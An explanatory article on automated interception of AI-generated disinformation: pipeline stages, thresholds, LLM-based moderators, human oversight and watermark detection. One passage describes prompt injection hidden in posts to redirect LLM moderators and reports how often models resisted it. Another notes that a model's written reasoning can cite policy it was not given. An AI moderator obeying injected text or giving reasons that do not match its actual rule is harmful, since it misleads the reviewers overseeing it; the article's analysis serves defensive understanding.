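# Automated interception of AI-generated disinformation and the limits of human oversight

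## What do these systems do, and where can they step in?

Automated interception of AI-generated disinformation means using software to find false or misleading content that someone made with a generative model and spread to deceive, and then to block it, show it to fewer people, label it or take it down. Social media platforms run most of this software. AI developers build some of it into their generators, and some governments run their own systems. The software acts on predictions, often before anyone has seen the post. It mistakenly removes some posts that broke no rule and leaves up some fakes that millions of people watch.

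In one such fake, a woman with a microphone stands in front of an angry crowd and reports that an unnamed colonel has led a coup in France and that President Emmanuel Macron may have fallen. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made the video with AI. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and then on Facebook, and it drew more than 12 million views, according to the AFP interview in Modern Ghana's *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets*. Euronews' *Ein Putsch in Frankreich* (2025) puts the figure at 13 million and adds that a worried African counterpart wrote to Macron asking what was going on. Macron asked Facebook to take the video down. By his account, Facebook answered that the video broke no rule.

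### Five chances to stop one video

The AI service can step in first, by refusing a prompt or by checking the finished clip and withholding it. Many social media platforms now run generators themselves. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public rules of 40 popular platforms and found that 17 offered their own AI tools, and that 14 of those 17 described controls on what the tools produce or how users may share it. But the service has little information to judge by at this stage. A script in which a reporter announces a coup could be for a film, and the service does not know where the clip will end up. It can more reliably mark the content for others to identify, using either a watermark (a hidden signal in the content itself) or provenance data (signed information, attached to the file, about how it was made). Gao and colleagues note that both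 the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI require providers to mark AI output.

The next stage is the upload, when the platform can look for such marks, run its own detectors, and compare the file with a list of known bad ones. It makes that comparison using hashes, short strings of characters computed from an image or video. Kayyali (2025) explains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that hashes let software recognise a copy, or a near copy, without storing the original. Hashes cannot catch a video that nobody has seen before, but they help once someone has identified the first copy and other users start to repost it.

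If the video gets through, the platform still controls how many people see it through the ranking software that fills each feed. It can demote a post, showing it to fewer people without removing it. Demotion is easy to undo, so an operator can use it on weaker evidence than removal would need.

As the video spreads, it produces evidence that did not exist at upload: a sudden jump in views, reports from users, and a pattern in which accounts share it. How much this evidence helps depends on whether someone acts on it. In October 2025, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin in which Catherine Connolly, a candidate for the Irish presidency, withdrew from the race. According to The Irish Times (2025), the bulletin stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views, and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after a newspaper contacted the company.

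The last chance to step in comes after journalists or fact-checkers have established that the content is false. The coup video reached this stage. According to Misbar (2025), France 24 found it still online three days after Macron first heard of it, with a small label indicating that the content might be digitally created or altered. It disappeared a few hours later. AFP found that the teenager had deleted it himself shortly after French news media started contacting him.

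That label suggests that Meta already suspected AI had made the video, so a failure of detection does not explain why it stayed up. The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025) reports that Meta removed the Irish bulletin for breaking its rules on impersonation. The bulletin showed synthetic copies of a real newsreader and a real candidate. The coup video, judging by press descriptions, used invented reporters and an unnamed colonel. Meta probably treated the two videos differently because of its rules, and a better detector would probably not have changed the outcome.

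### Three questions that people run together

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive; without that intent, it is misinformation. AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model made or substantially altered, whether or not it deceives anyone. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms they studied defined AI-generated content or a related term, and those definitions differ. TikTok counts anything that machine learning generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production.

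Checking a suspicious post involves three separate questions: whether AI made it, whether it is false, and whether the accounts spreading it are deceiving people about who they are. The first requires evidence about the file, the second evidence about the world, and the third evidence about the accounts, so a tool built to answer one may be of little use for the others.

The answers to these questions often differ. During the French riots of October 2026, a picture circulated of an elderly couple in their underwear whom rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) established that the picture was fake, although the riots were real. In another case, a clip showed Macron kissing a man. The earliest copy Full Fact found had a French caption presenting it as the president's holiday "according to AI". Later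 posts on X presented a still from the clip as breaking news, and the picture reached six million views there. A detector that looked only at the images would have had no basis for scoring the joke and the hoax differently, because the difference was in the caption.

Conversely, a genuine video of a protest gets the answers no, no and yes if fifty fake accounts promote it within the same hour. Platforms call this kind of promotion coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing.

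Sometimes the answer to all three questions is yes. On 1 March 2026, a synthetic broadcast in the style of Burkina Faso's state television announced that the country was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. An investigation by RFI and France 24, carried in allAfrica's *West Africa*, found that an account called Scoop Africa posted it at 1:04 a.m. and one called La Dépêche africaine posted it four minutes later. Both posed as news outlets and belonged to a network of about ten similar accounts. Scoop Africa had previously used the name of a supposed Russian political scientist, which analysis of the video could not have revealed.

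The coup video was false and made with AI, and AFP's reporting points to one teenager working for himself. Macron had feared foreign interference before anyone knew who was behind it. The boy told AFP that he wanted advertising money, of which he made seven euros, and that he also wanted to scare people. That stated intent is enough to call the video disinformation, but it came from an interview that no software had access to.

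### What an operator can do about a post

The possible actions differ in severity, and also in whether the person on the receiving end finds out.

| Action | What happens | Does the user usually hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to generate | The AI service declines the prompt or withholds the result | Yes, on screen |
| Block | The platform rejects the post at upload | Usually, as a failed upload |
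| Hold | The post waits for a further check before others can see it | Sometimes |
| Demote | The post reaches fewer feeds | Often not |
| Label | A notice appears beside the post | Yes, and so does everyone else |
| Remove | The platform takes the post down | Usually, with a way to appeal |
| Disable the account | The user loses access | Usually, though the reasons may be thin |

Demotion is the action users are least likely to notice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for demoting their posts as well as for removing them, but elsewhere a falling view count may be the only sign. Platforms can also give little explanation for disabling an account, the most severe action. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation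 decisions, recommended that Meta explain more clearly why it disables accounts.

Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 25 applied their existing rules to AI-generated content and 18 had some form of disclosure or labelling, but only five restricted such content when it was otherwise harmless. Six limited the money that users could earn from it, which is directly relevant to a case like the teenager's. These figures describe the policies that platforms had published by the spring of 2025, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that what platforms do in practice may differ.

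### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these actions start with a classifier, a model that scores how strongly a post or an account fits a category such as "likely misinformation". The system acts when the score passes a threshold, and one classifier can have several thresholds. Kayyali describes hate-speech systems in which posts with middling scores go to a human reviewer and only those with very high scores are removed automatically.

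Suppose users upload 1,000 videos in an hour, and 20 of them are AI-generated disinformation. The base rate, the share of all content that falls in the target category, is then 2%. The classifier flags 30 videos, of which 15 are disinformation, and misses the other five disinformation videos. The remaining 15 flagged videos are false positives, meaning they were flagged by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are disinformation, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of disinformation videos that the classifier flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.

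Another measure is accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. In the example, the system correctly flagged 15 fakes and left 965 innocent videos alone, so it was right 980 times out of 1,000, or 98%. But a system that flagged nothing would also have been right 980 times. When the base rate is low, high accuracy is very weak evidence that a system works, and an operator who wants to show that it does needs to publish precision and recall.

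Moving the threshold usually reduces one type of error and increases the other. When Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would require much higher confidence before taking content down, he was accepting more missed violations to get fewer wrongful removals.

### Three places for a person

"Human oversight" can describe quite different jobs. In the most demanding version, the software proposes actions, such as removals, and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. In a looser version, the software acts alone while staff watch its error rates, check samples, and adjust a model or switch it off when something looks wrong. A person may instead review only the decisions that users appeal.

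In the appeals-only version, operators learn something about wrongful removals but almost nothing about undetected disinformation, because the maker of a fake that the system misses has no reason to complain. Users also can't contest demotions they don't know about.

Meta promises that "people will remain at the center" of its approach. The details in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) fit the second and third versions better than the first. Experts write the policies, compare each model with the company's most experienced reviewers before launch, and monitor it afterwards. People also make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. For a removed post, Meta promises an appeal but does not specify on the page that a person will decide it.

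### From matching copies to language models as reviewers

The earliest large systems only detected copies of known material. In 2007 YouTube announced Content ID, which matches uploads against copyrighted material, and in 2009 Microsoft helped develop PhotoDNA, which does the same for images of child sexual abuse. Kayyali dates the shift to machine learning to June 2017, when Google said it would train classifiers to find terrorist and violent extremist content. Meta began filtering violent extremism automatically the same year, according to Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all’intelligenza artificiale*. Software could now flag new posts as well as copies, and over the next few years platforms extended it to more types of content.

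Dhamani and Engler write in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier* that a new rule might require people to collect and sort thousands of examples before these classifiers could be trained, and that a shortage of sorted examples is largely why platforms did badly outside English. A large language model can start with far fewer examples. In August 2023 OpenAI described a procedure in which experts write a policy and label a small set of posts. GPT-4 then labels the same posts from the policy text alone, and the experts use the disagreements to find unclear wording in the policy.

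On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxing some of its rules on misinformation, and focusing its automatic filters on illegal and high-severity content. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user report before acting. These changes made Meta less likely to intervene against false but legal news at upload or after a fact-check, and more reliant on users during the early spread. Meta also said it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting on them.

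By 2026, large language models were starting to give the first opinion on posts rather than the second. In March, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation companies, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools ran on large language models. In June, the Financial Times reported that such models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to replace nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). This changes the most demanding kind of oversight, because a review request used to send an individual post to a person.

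Meta says that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. Infobae notes that these figures come from internal tests, that nobody outside Meta has verified them, and that the published accounts do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that, amid staff cuts, the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Staff complaints can't establish an error rate either. There is even less evidence on disinformation, because the early results that Meta (2026) published in March concern scams, account takeovers, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and include no figure for false news.

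## How does a pipeline turn a post into a decision?

A pipeline is the chain of steps from a post's arrival to whatever the platform does about it. Platforms order the steps mostly by cost. Comparing a file with a list costs almost nothing, running a large model over a video costs much more, and a reviewer's time costs more still. The cheapest checks therefore come first, and each step passes on only some of the posts it receives. The drawback is that a post wrongly cleared at an early step never reaches the better checks later on.

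### Matching against known items

The platform first compares the upload with a bank of images and videos that it has already ruled on. Exact copies are easy to find because their hashes are identical. To find near-copies, platforms use hashes that change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, and the software counts the positions at which two hashes differ. As an illustration, if a hash has 64 positions and the operator accepts up to 8 differences, the system might catch a copy that someone had compressed or cropped a little. A stricter limit could miss that copy, while a limit of 20 would probably also match unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

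Re-edited videos take more work. Platforms typically use a retrieval system to pull likely matches from a very large collection, as *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) explains, and then compare the upload with each candidate. The comparison can reject poor candidates, but it can't recover a correct match that the search missed.

When the system finds a match, the platform can reuse its earlier decision and stop there.

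### Signals and a first filter

If a post matches nothing, the software has to turn it into signals a model can use, such as video frames, a speech transcript, the caption, and the account's history. It usually converts the frames into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for similar pictures.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who work at TikTok, describe in *Filter-And-Refine* how the platform uses embeddings to decide which videos get an expensive check. A "router" compares each new video with a bank of seed videos, examples of high-risk content that annotators or a clustering algorithm picked out. It excludes a video from further checks if the video isn't similar enough to any seed. In production, the router excluded 97.5% of traffic, and a "ranker", a large language model that also accepts images, scored the remaining 2.5%. This arrangement cost 1.5% as much as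 running the large model on every video would have.

In an offline test, the ranker scored 61.3 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and here runs from 0 to 100, against 36.8 for an older type of classifier. In a live trial on 12 types of violation, the system acted on 41% more content and its precision rose by 19%. These are the company's own results. Wang and colleagues drew the 50,000 videos for the offline test from those that the router had passed on, so a harmful video that the router had dropped could not lower the score. They acknowledge that the router can cause missed detections, but this test could not measure how many.

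A router like this is most likely to miss a new type of fake, because it selects videos by their resemblance to past cases. Staff can add a seed without retraining anything, but someone has to notice the fake first.

### Two ways of giving a model the rule

The older method is to train a classifier on posts that people have labelled according to a policy, until its outputs match their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier is not given the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the labelled posts have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

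*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer method, in which the operator writes the policy into a large language model's prompt, adds the post, and asks which category the post belongs to. Software can restrict the model to a fixed list of answers.

The operator usually wants a score as well as an answer. A language model assigns a number to every word it might produce next, and software can convert those numbers into probabilities. TikTok's ranker can answer only "Yes" or "No". If the model assigns them the numbers y and n, the score for "Yes" is e^y / (e^y + e^n). With illustrative values of y = 2.0 and n = 0.6, the score is 0.80.

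Suppose a policy bans synthetic videos of real officials announcing things they never announced. The coup video would probably not break it, because it seems to have shown no real official. With the newer method, an operator could add "or reporting a coup that did not happen", and the model would apply the new wording to the next upload. With a trained classifier, staff would first have to collect and label examples of fake coup reports. But the newer model would still need some way to establish that no coup had happened, because the added wording gives it only a rule.

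#### How well does it work?

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Each takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning, and gives a conclusion. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test with several policies in the prompt at once. Safety Reasoner, a similar model that OpenAI keeps for its own use, scored 52.2%.

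These scores understate how often the model is right about a single policy, because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. For example, a hypothetical model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right about 47% of the time. On an older public set of moderation examples, the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9. OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model working directly from the policy.

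TikTok's results support the same conclusion. Before Wang and colleagues trained it for moderation, the language model behind their ranker had an F1 score of 31.3, below the older classifier. Its score improved greatly after they trained it on a data mixture that included about 100,000 labelled moderation examples. The model was small by current standards, so a newer one might need less training. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a prompt alone is enough for difficult video.

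A pipeline's decisions can also depend on how its policy is worded. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, took 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify them under several versions of the same policy. A version with bullet points and sections did best, and a wordy one did worst. A version with altered punctuation and a concise version had almost the same average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but gave different verdicts on some of the texts. Two versions can each get about 21% of the texts wrong without making their errors on the same texts. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the two prompts, even though some users' posts would be removed under one and left up under the other.

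Palla and colleagues think that large sets of labelled examples give some protection against errors, because one badly labelled post matters little among thousands. A prompt has no such redundancy, so the policy's meaning depends on one piece of text.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) raises the further problem that a platform may not control the instructions that take priority over its moderation policy. Model developers train their systems to rank some instructions above others, and they rank their own above those of a platform that uses the model. The paper concludes that such models should only assist human decisions. It is an argument and reports no new experiment, but part of the concern can be tested. A post can contain text meant to give the model orders, a trick known as prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests, the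 larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted such attempts 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the rates in moderation could be quite different.

OpenAI presents the written reasoning as a way for developers to understand how the model reaches a decision, but warns in its technical report that the reasoning can include policy language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt. A reviewer who relied on it could check a post against a rule the platform doesn't have.

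Some newer systems combine the two approaches. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests Jev and Laya, two models that accept written rules like a language model but directly return a choice or a probability, as a classifier does. In some conditions, the models also received the five most similar posts from a set of past decisions. These precedents generally helped Jev. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from innocent posts. An operator who saw only that Laya was flagging more posts could easily mistake this for an improvement.

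Almost none of this evidence concerns disinformation. Mazzoni and Failla used Reddit communities' rules, Facebook's hate-speech policy, and three sets of harmful or offensive posts. In most of these cases, the post itself contains much of what a model needs to judge it, whereas a false news report often does not.

### Combining the scores

By now a post may have several scores, and the pipeline has to turn them into one decision. Suppose two classifiers give a post 0.7 and 0.5. Taking the higher score gives 0.7, and averaging gives 0.6. Another method calculates the probability that at least one of the two is right. If the scores are independent, that is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, only the last method would lead to action.

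Wang and colleagues tried four methods of combining the TikTok ranker's score for a specific type of violation with its score for the video overall. The choice of method made little difference, with all four finishing within 0.2 points of one another on a 100-point measure. Both scores came from the same model processing the same video, so combining them probably added little information.

The choice matters more when the scores measure different things. It makes sense to ask whether at least one score is right if each concerns a separate violation, such as nudity or graphic violence. But a rule against AI-generated disinformation applies only when several things are true together. For illustration, if a video has a 0.9 chance of being AI-made and a 0.3 chance of being false, and the two are independent, the chance that it is both is only 0.27. The 0.9 would be enough to label the video as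 synthetic, but it would be a poor reason to remove it as disinformation.

### When is a score high enough to act on?

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, Cw the cost of acting wrongly on an innocent post, and Cm the cost of missing a violation. If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × Cm. Acting is the cheaper choice when

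p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

To illustrate, suppose a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, so Cw = 4 and Cm = 1. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8. Now suppose the post reports a coup on a tense night and a miss would be much more serious, so Cm = 12. The threshold falls to 4/16, or 0.25. A post that scores 0.5 stays up at the higher threshold and comes down at the lower one, although the model is the same.

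The system can also send the post to a human reviewer, at cost r. Assume for now that reviewers are always right, which overstates their accuracy. Review then has a lower expected cost than leaving the post up when p is above r/Cm, and a lower expected cost than automatic removal when p is below 1 − r/Cw. With Cw = 4, Cm = 1 and r = 0.2, the system should leave up posts below 0.2, remove those above 0.95, and send the rest to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a roughly similar process, in which the system may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain and queues less certain cases for staff.

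The formula is simple, but an operator must still decide whose costs to count and how large they are. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the moderation vendor Zefr, estimated these costs in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error on the business a company would lose as customers left. By these estimates, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Their system accepted the model's decision unless its estimated chance of being right fell below a threshold, and the cheapest threshold was usually close to 0.5. A person would therefore see mainly the posts on which the model was more likely wrong than right.

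That might be a sensible result for the company paying the reviewers. But if a fake video causes panic or affects how people vote, most of the damage falls on people other than the platform, and lost customers are a poor measure of it. An operator that counts only its own losses will probably set Cm too low for disinformation. It could also set Cw too low, because a user whose post disappears may stay for lack of an alternative.

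Besides "yes" and "no", Bachar and colleagues also give the model two labels for uncertain cases, one for inconclusive evidence and one for an inconclusive policy definition. They propose sending posts with too little evidence to senior reviewers, and using gaps in the policy to update the guidelines or retrain the model. This seems well suited to disinformation, where a reviewer may not know yet whether an event happened.

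#### Is the score really a probability?

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of posts with p = 0.8 are violations. The conversion from "Yes" and "No" always produces a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. If only half the posts scoring 0.8 were violations, an operator using the 0.8 threshold would make far more wrongful removals than intended.

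Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence could help select posts for review in several of their tests, although it was not consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence was less useful for separating its errors from its correct decisions. Bachar and colleagues found that asking language models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and worsened calibration. Generating reasoning for a reviewer to read may therefore make the confidence score less suitable for choosing which posts to review.

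Calibration also depends on which posts reach the model. TikTok's ranker learned from the mix of videos that the router passed to it. If engineers changed the router to let through more videos that break no rules, the same ranker score would probably mean a lower chance of a violation. They would then need to adjust the threshold, even though the ranker hadn't changed.

### Few targets, many flags

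A seemingly good classifier can make many mistakes when its targets are rare. In an illustrative case, a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are AI-generated disinformation. The classifier has a recall of 90%, so it correctly flags 9,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990,000 innocent posts, or 99,900, so only about 8% of all flagged posts are disinformation.

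An 8% chance is far below even the threshold of 0.25, so the platform can't justify removing everything the classifier flags. Sending it all to people means 108,900 reviews a day. If one person can do 420 in an eight-hour shift, at about 69 seconds each, the platform needs about 260 reviewers on duty every day for this one category.

Reducing the false flags makes a dramatic difference:

| Illustrative case | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewers needed |
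|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% of innocent posts flagged | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 260 |
| 90% recall, 0.01% of innocent posts flagged | 9,000 | 999 | 90% | 24 |
| 60% recall, 0.01% of innocent posts flagged | 6,000 | 999 | 86% | 17 |

Getting the results in the middle row requires a better classifier. An operator who only raises the threshold on the old one would probably get results closer to the last row, because a higher threshold also lets some fakes through. The workload falls by more than 90% and precision is high, but the system misses 4,000 fakes a day instead of 1,000, an increase that a report giving only precision would not show.

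This is also partly why platforms put filters in series. Suppose a router passes on 2.5% of the same 10 million posts, or 250,000, including 9,500 of the 10,000 targets. The base rate rises from 0.1% to 3.8%. If the next model catches 95% of the targets it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent posts, it produces 9,025 correct flags and 2,405 false ones. Its precision is 79%, compared with 8% in the earlier example, although the false-flag rate is 1% in both.

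That is probably too optimistic. The innocent posts that get past the router are the ones that most resemble violations, so they will be harder than average for the next model to classify. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, precision would drop to 43%. In either case, the pipeline misses the 500 targets that the router discarded.

### What happens while a post waits?

A correct decision about disinformation may achieve very little if it comes late, which the calculation so far does not account for. As an illustration, a post that starts with 1,000 views and doubles its total every hour has 4,000 views after two hours and 64,000 after six. A reviewer who removes it after six hours instead of two allows another 60,000 views, 32,000 of them in the last hour.

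Real posts don't keep doubling like this. At that rate a post would pass 4 million views in 12 hours, while the fake RTÉ bulletin about the Irish presidential race drew nearly 30,000 in about that time. But early growth can be fast enough that most of the benefit of review is lost if a post waits hours in the queue.

Queues also get longer when there are too few reviewers. If the platform in the earlier example had 200 reviewers instead of the 260 it needed, they could handle 84,000 of the 108,900 flagged posts each day. After three days, 74,700 posts would be waiting, about seven hours of work for the entire team. The operator can slow the posts down, choose which ones to review first, or both.

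#### Temporary demotion

Temporary demotion limits a suspicious post's reach until a reviewer has looked at it. Suppose a post's views double every hour, and after two hours, at 4,000 views, the platform cuts its further views to a tenth of what they would have been. When a reviewer looks at it four hours later, it has 10,000 views instead of 64,000.

The action rule also allows demotion at a lower score than removal. Suppose a wrongful demotion does 0.5 units of harm, a wrongful removal does 4, and a miss does 1. If demotion prevents 90% of the harm from a miss, its threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, compared with 0.8 for removal. These figures are illustrative too, and the demotion threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a wrongful demotion does little harm.

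Temporary demotion can also harm innocent posts. An innocent post on the same growth path would also lose 54,000 views by the sixth hour, and a reviewer who clears it can't restore the hours when people were interested. This hardly matters for a holiday photo, but for a genuine video of police violence on the night of a protest, it could be nearly as bad as removal. If the platform demoted everything that the classifier with 8% precision flagged, it would hold back about 11 innocent posts for each real target. If no one ever reviews a post, its demotion becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

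A slow check involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait for their results. The system can still step in if it detects something unsafe, but users may see the content before the check has finished.

#### Putting the queue in order

A platform can also have its reviewers look first at the posts where a decision would prevent the most harm. For example, one post might have a 0.9 chance of being disinformation and probably get 2,000 more views, while another has a 0.2 chance and will probably get 500,000 (illustrative figures). Multiplying the chance by the views gives 1,800 expected views of disinformation for the first post and 100,000 for the second, so the reviewer should start with the second, even though it is probably not disinformation.

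Meta's published system follows similar reasoning. It first uses automation to send posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). It then ranks posts by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule, Meta said in November 2024. Before this system, reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor matters or posts that clearly broke no rule.

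A system that acts before a post has spread has to predict how many people will see it. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* describes a Facebook model that learned to do this from the view counts of past posts and information such as current trends and whether only friends could see the post. This prediction is probably least accurate for an unknown account whose first video suddenly spreads widely.

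Ranking by reach means that reviewers may never get to posts with small audiences, such as a false rumour in a village group or a wrongly demoted post from a minor account. The effect could also build up over time. Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so the software may improve least on the kinds of post that reviewers rarely see.

Demotion and ranking can also interfere with each other. If the queue ranks posts by how fast people are sharing them, demoting a post will slow its sharing and push it down the queue, so it could stay demoted for a long time. An operator can avoid this by ranking posts by their predicted reach without the demotion, but nobody can check that prediction directly.

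### One decision, many copies

Once someone decides that a post breaks the rules, the platform can add the image or video to its matching bank and apply the decision to every copy. This is the fastest response to a fake that people keep reposting, but a single wrong decision can cause thousands of wrongful removals.

Meta wrongly added a cartoon showing police violence in Colombia to one of its banks, and the system then removed copies from across the platform. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won. But each successful appeal corrected only the decision about that user's post. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the system kept removing other copies.

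The action rule suggests how carefully to check a bank entry. If a decision will apply to 100 copies, the harm from a wrongful removal and the harm from a miss both become 100 times larger, so the threshold for acting stays the same. But the cost of reviewing the original does not grow. With the earlier illustrative figures of Cw = 4, Cm = 1 and r = 0.2, a person should review a single post when its score is between 0.2 and 0.95, but for 100 copies the range widens to between 0.002 and 0.9995. A person should therefore check almost everything before it enters a bank, and a second reviewer may well be worth the money for an image that is spreading widely.

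A decision that is correct for one post can be wrong for other copies of the same picture, because a bank matches only the picture, not the text posted with it. The fake image of Macron kissing a man was a joke under one caption and a hoax under another, and an automatic match would have treated both posts alike. The same problem affects journalists who repost a fake to expose it. In these cases, labelling every copy would do less harm than removing them all, since a notice that the picture is synthetic is true under any caption.

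Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports that the company had begun testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses patterns in appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. The Board also wanted a limit on how long a wrongly banked item could stay in the bank after someone had flagged it for another review. Both measures would have helped with the cartoon, but they would do much less about a fake that a reviewer had wrongly cleared. If the platform reuses that decision whenever someone reports another copy, every copy stays up, and there are no successful appeals to reveal the mistake.

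## How well can software tell that content was made by AI?

A matching bank recognises only items that someone has already ruled on, so a platform needs another way to spot new fakes. Software can look for a mark that the generator added on purpose, such as provenance data or a watermark, or for traces that it left by accident. A mark is strong evidence that AI made the content, but its absence proves very little. Software can check any file for accidental traces, but this method produces more mistakes, especially with short texts and with videos that people have reposted many times.

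### Provenance data

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group with Meta on its steering committee. A generator that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the file, includes a hash of the file, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A platform can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file or the record.

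A valid record from an image generator is close to proof that the generator made the picture, but it doesn't show that the picture is deceptive. A valid record from a camera is somewhat weaker evidence that a scene was real, because someone can photograph a screen.

A missing record is very weak evidence that content wasn't made by AI. Some generators never write one, and the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) notes that users can easily strip the metadata before they post. People who make deceptive videos have a strong reason to do this. Honest users can lose the record too, because some apps discard metadata when they process a file.

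Even an intact mark has no effect if the platform doesn't check for it. Images from Meta's assistant, Meta AI, carry a note of their origin in a metadata field called Digital Source Type, while OpenAI and Google put this information in a C2PA record. IPTC, the press-industry standards body behind the field, reports that in early 2026 Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't checking the field. An image could therefore lose its label by moving from Instagram to LinkedIn, even with its metadata unchanged. Anyone can also add an unsigned field to a genuine photo, falsely marking it as AI-generated.

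### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of metadata. SynthID, Google's watermarking system, uses one neural network to make tiny changes across an image and another to recognise them.

If Google's detector finds the watermark, a Google tool very probably made or edited the picture. A holiday photo with one object removed may carry the same watermark as one that AI generated entirely. If the detector finds no watermark, the picture might be genuine, come from another company's generator, or have lost its watermark through later changes. To rule out even the well-known generators, a checker would need a working detector for each. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

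#### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus to the model's score for each green word. This makes a green word more likely to be chosen over a red one that fits about equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one word fits, as with "Faso" after "Burkina".

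To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists at each position and counts the green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text should be about half green. Let n be the number of words and G the number of green ones. The test calculates

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2),

which is how far the count lies above the expected number, measured in standard deviations. The following figures are illustrative and treat each word as one unit, although real models often split words into smaller pieces called tokens.

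| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | z | Chance of a count this high in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 13 | 10 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 60 words | 39 | 30 | 2.3 | 1.4% |
| 200 words | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | About 0.001% |
| 200 words, half of them later replaced | 115 | 100 | 2.1 | 2% |

The first three texts are all 65% green, so the watermark is equally strong in each. Longer texts give stronger evidence because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with its square root. About one in eight unmarked 20-word posts would contain at least as many green words as the marked one. An operator who acted only when z reached 4 would need about 180 words at this watermark strength, and many social media posts are far shorter.

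Rewriting also weakens the evidence. The last row assumes that half the replacement words happen to be green. With the method described here, the loss would be greater because each new word also changes the list for the next word.

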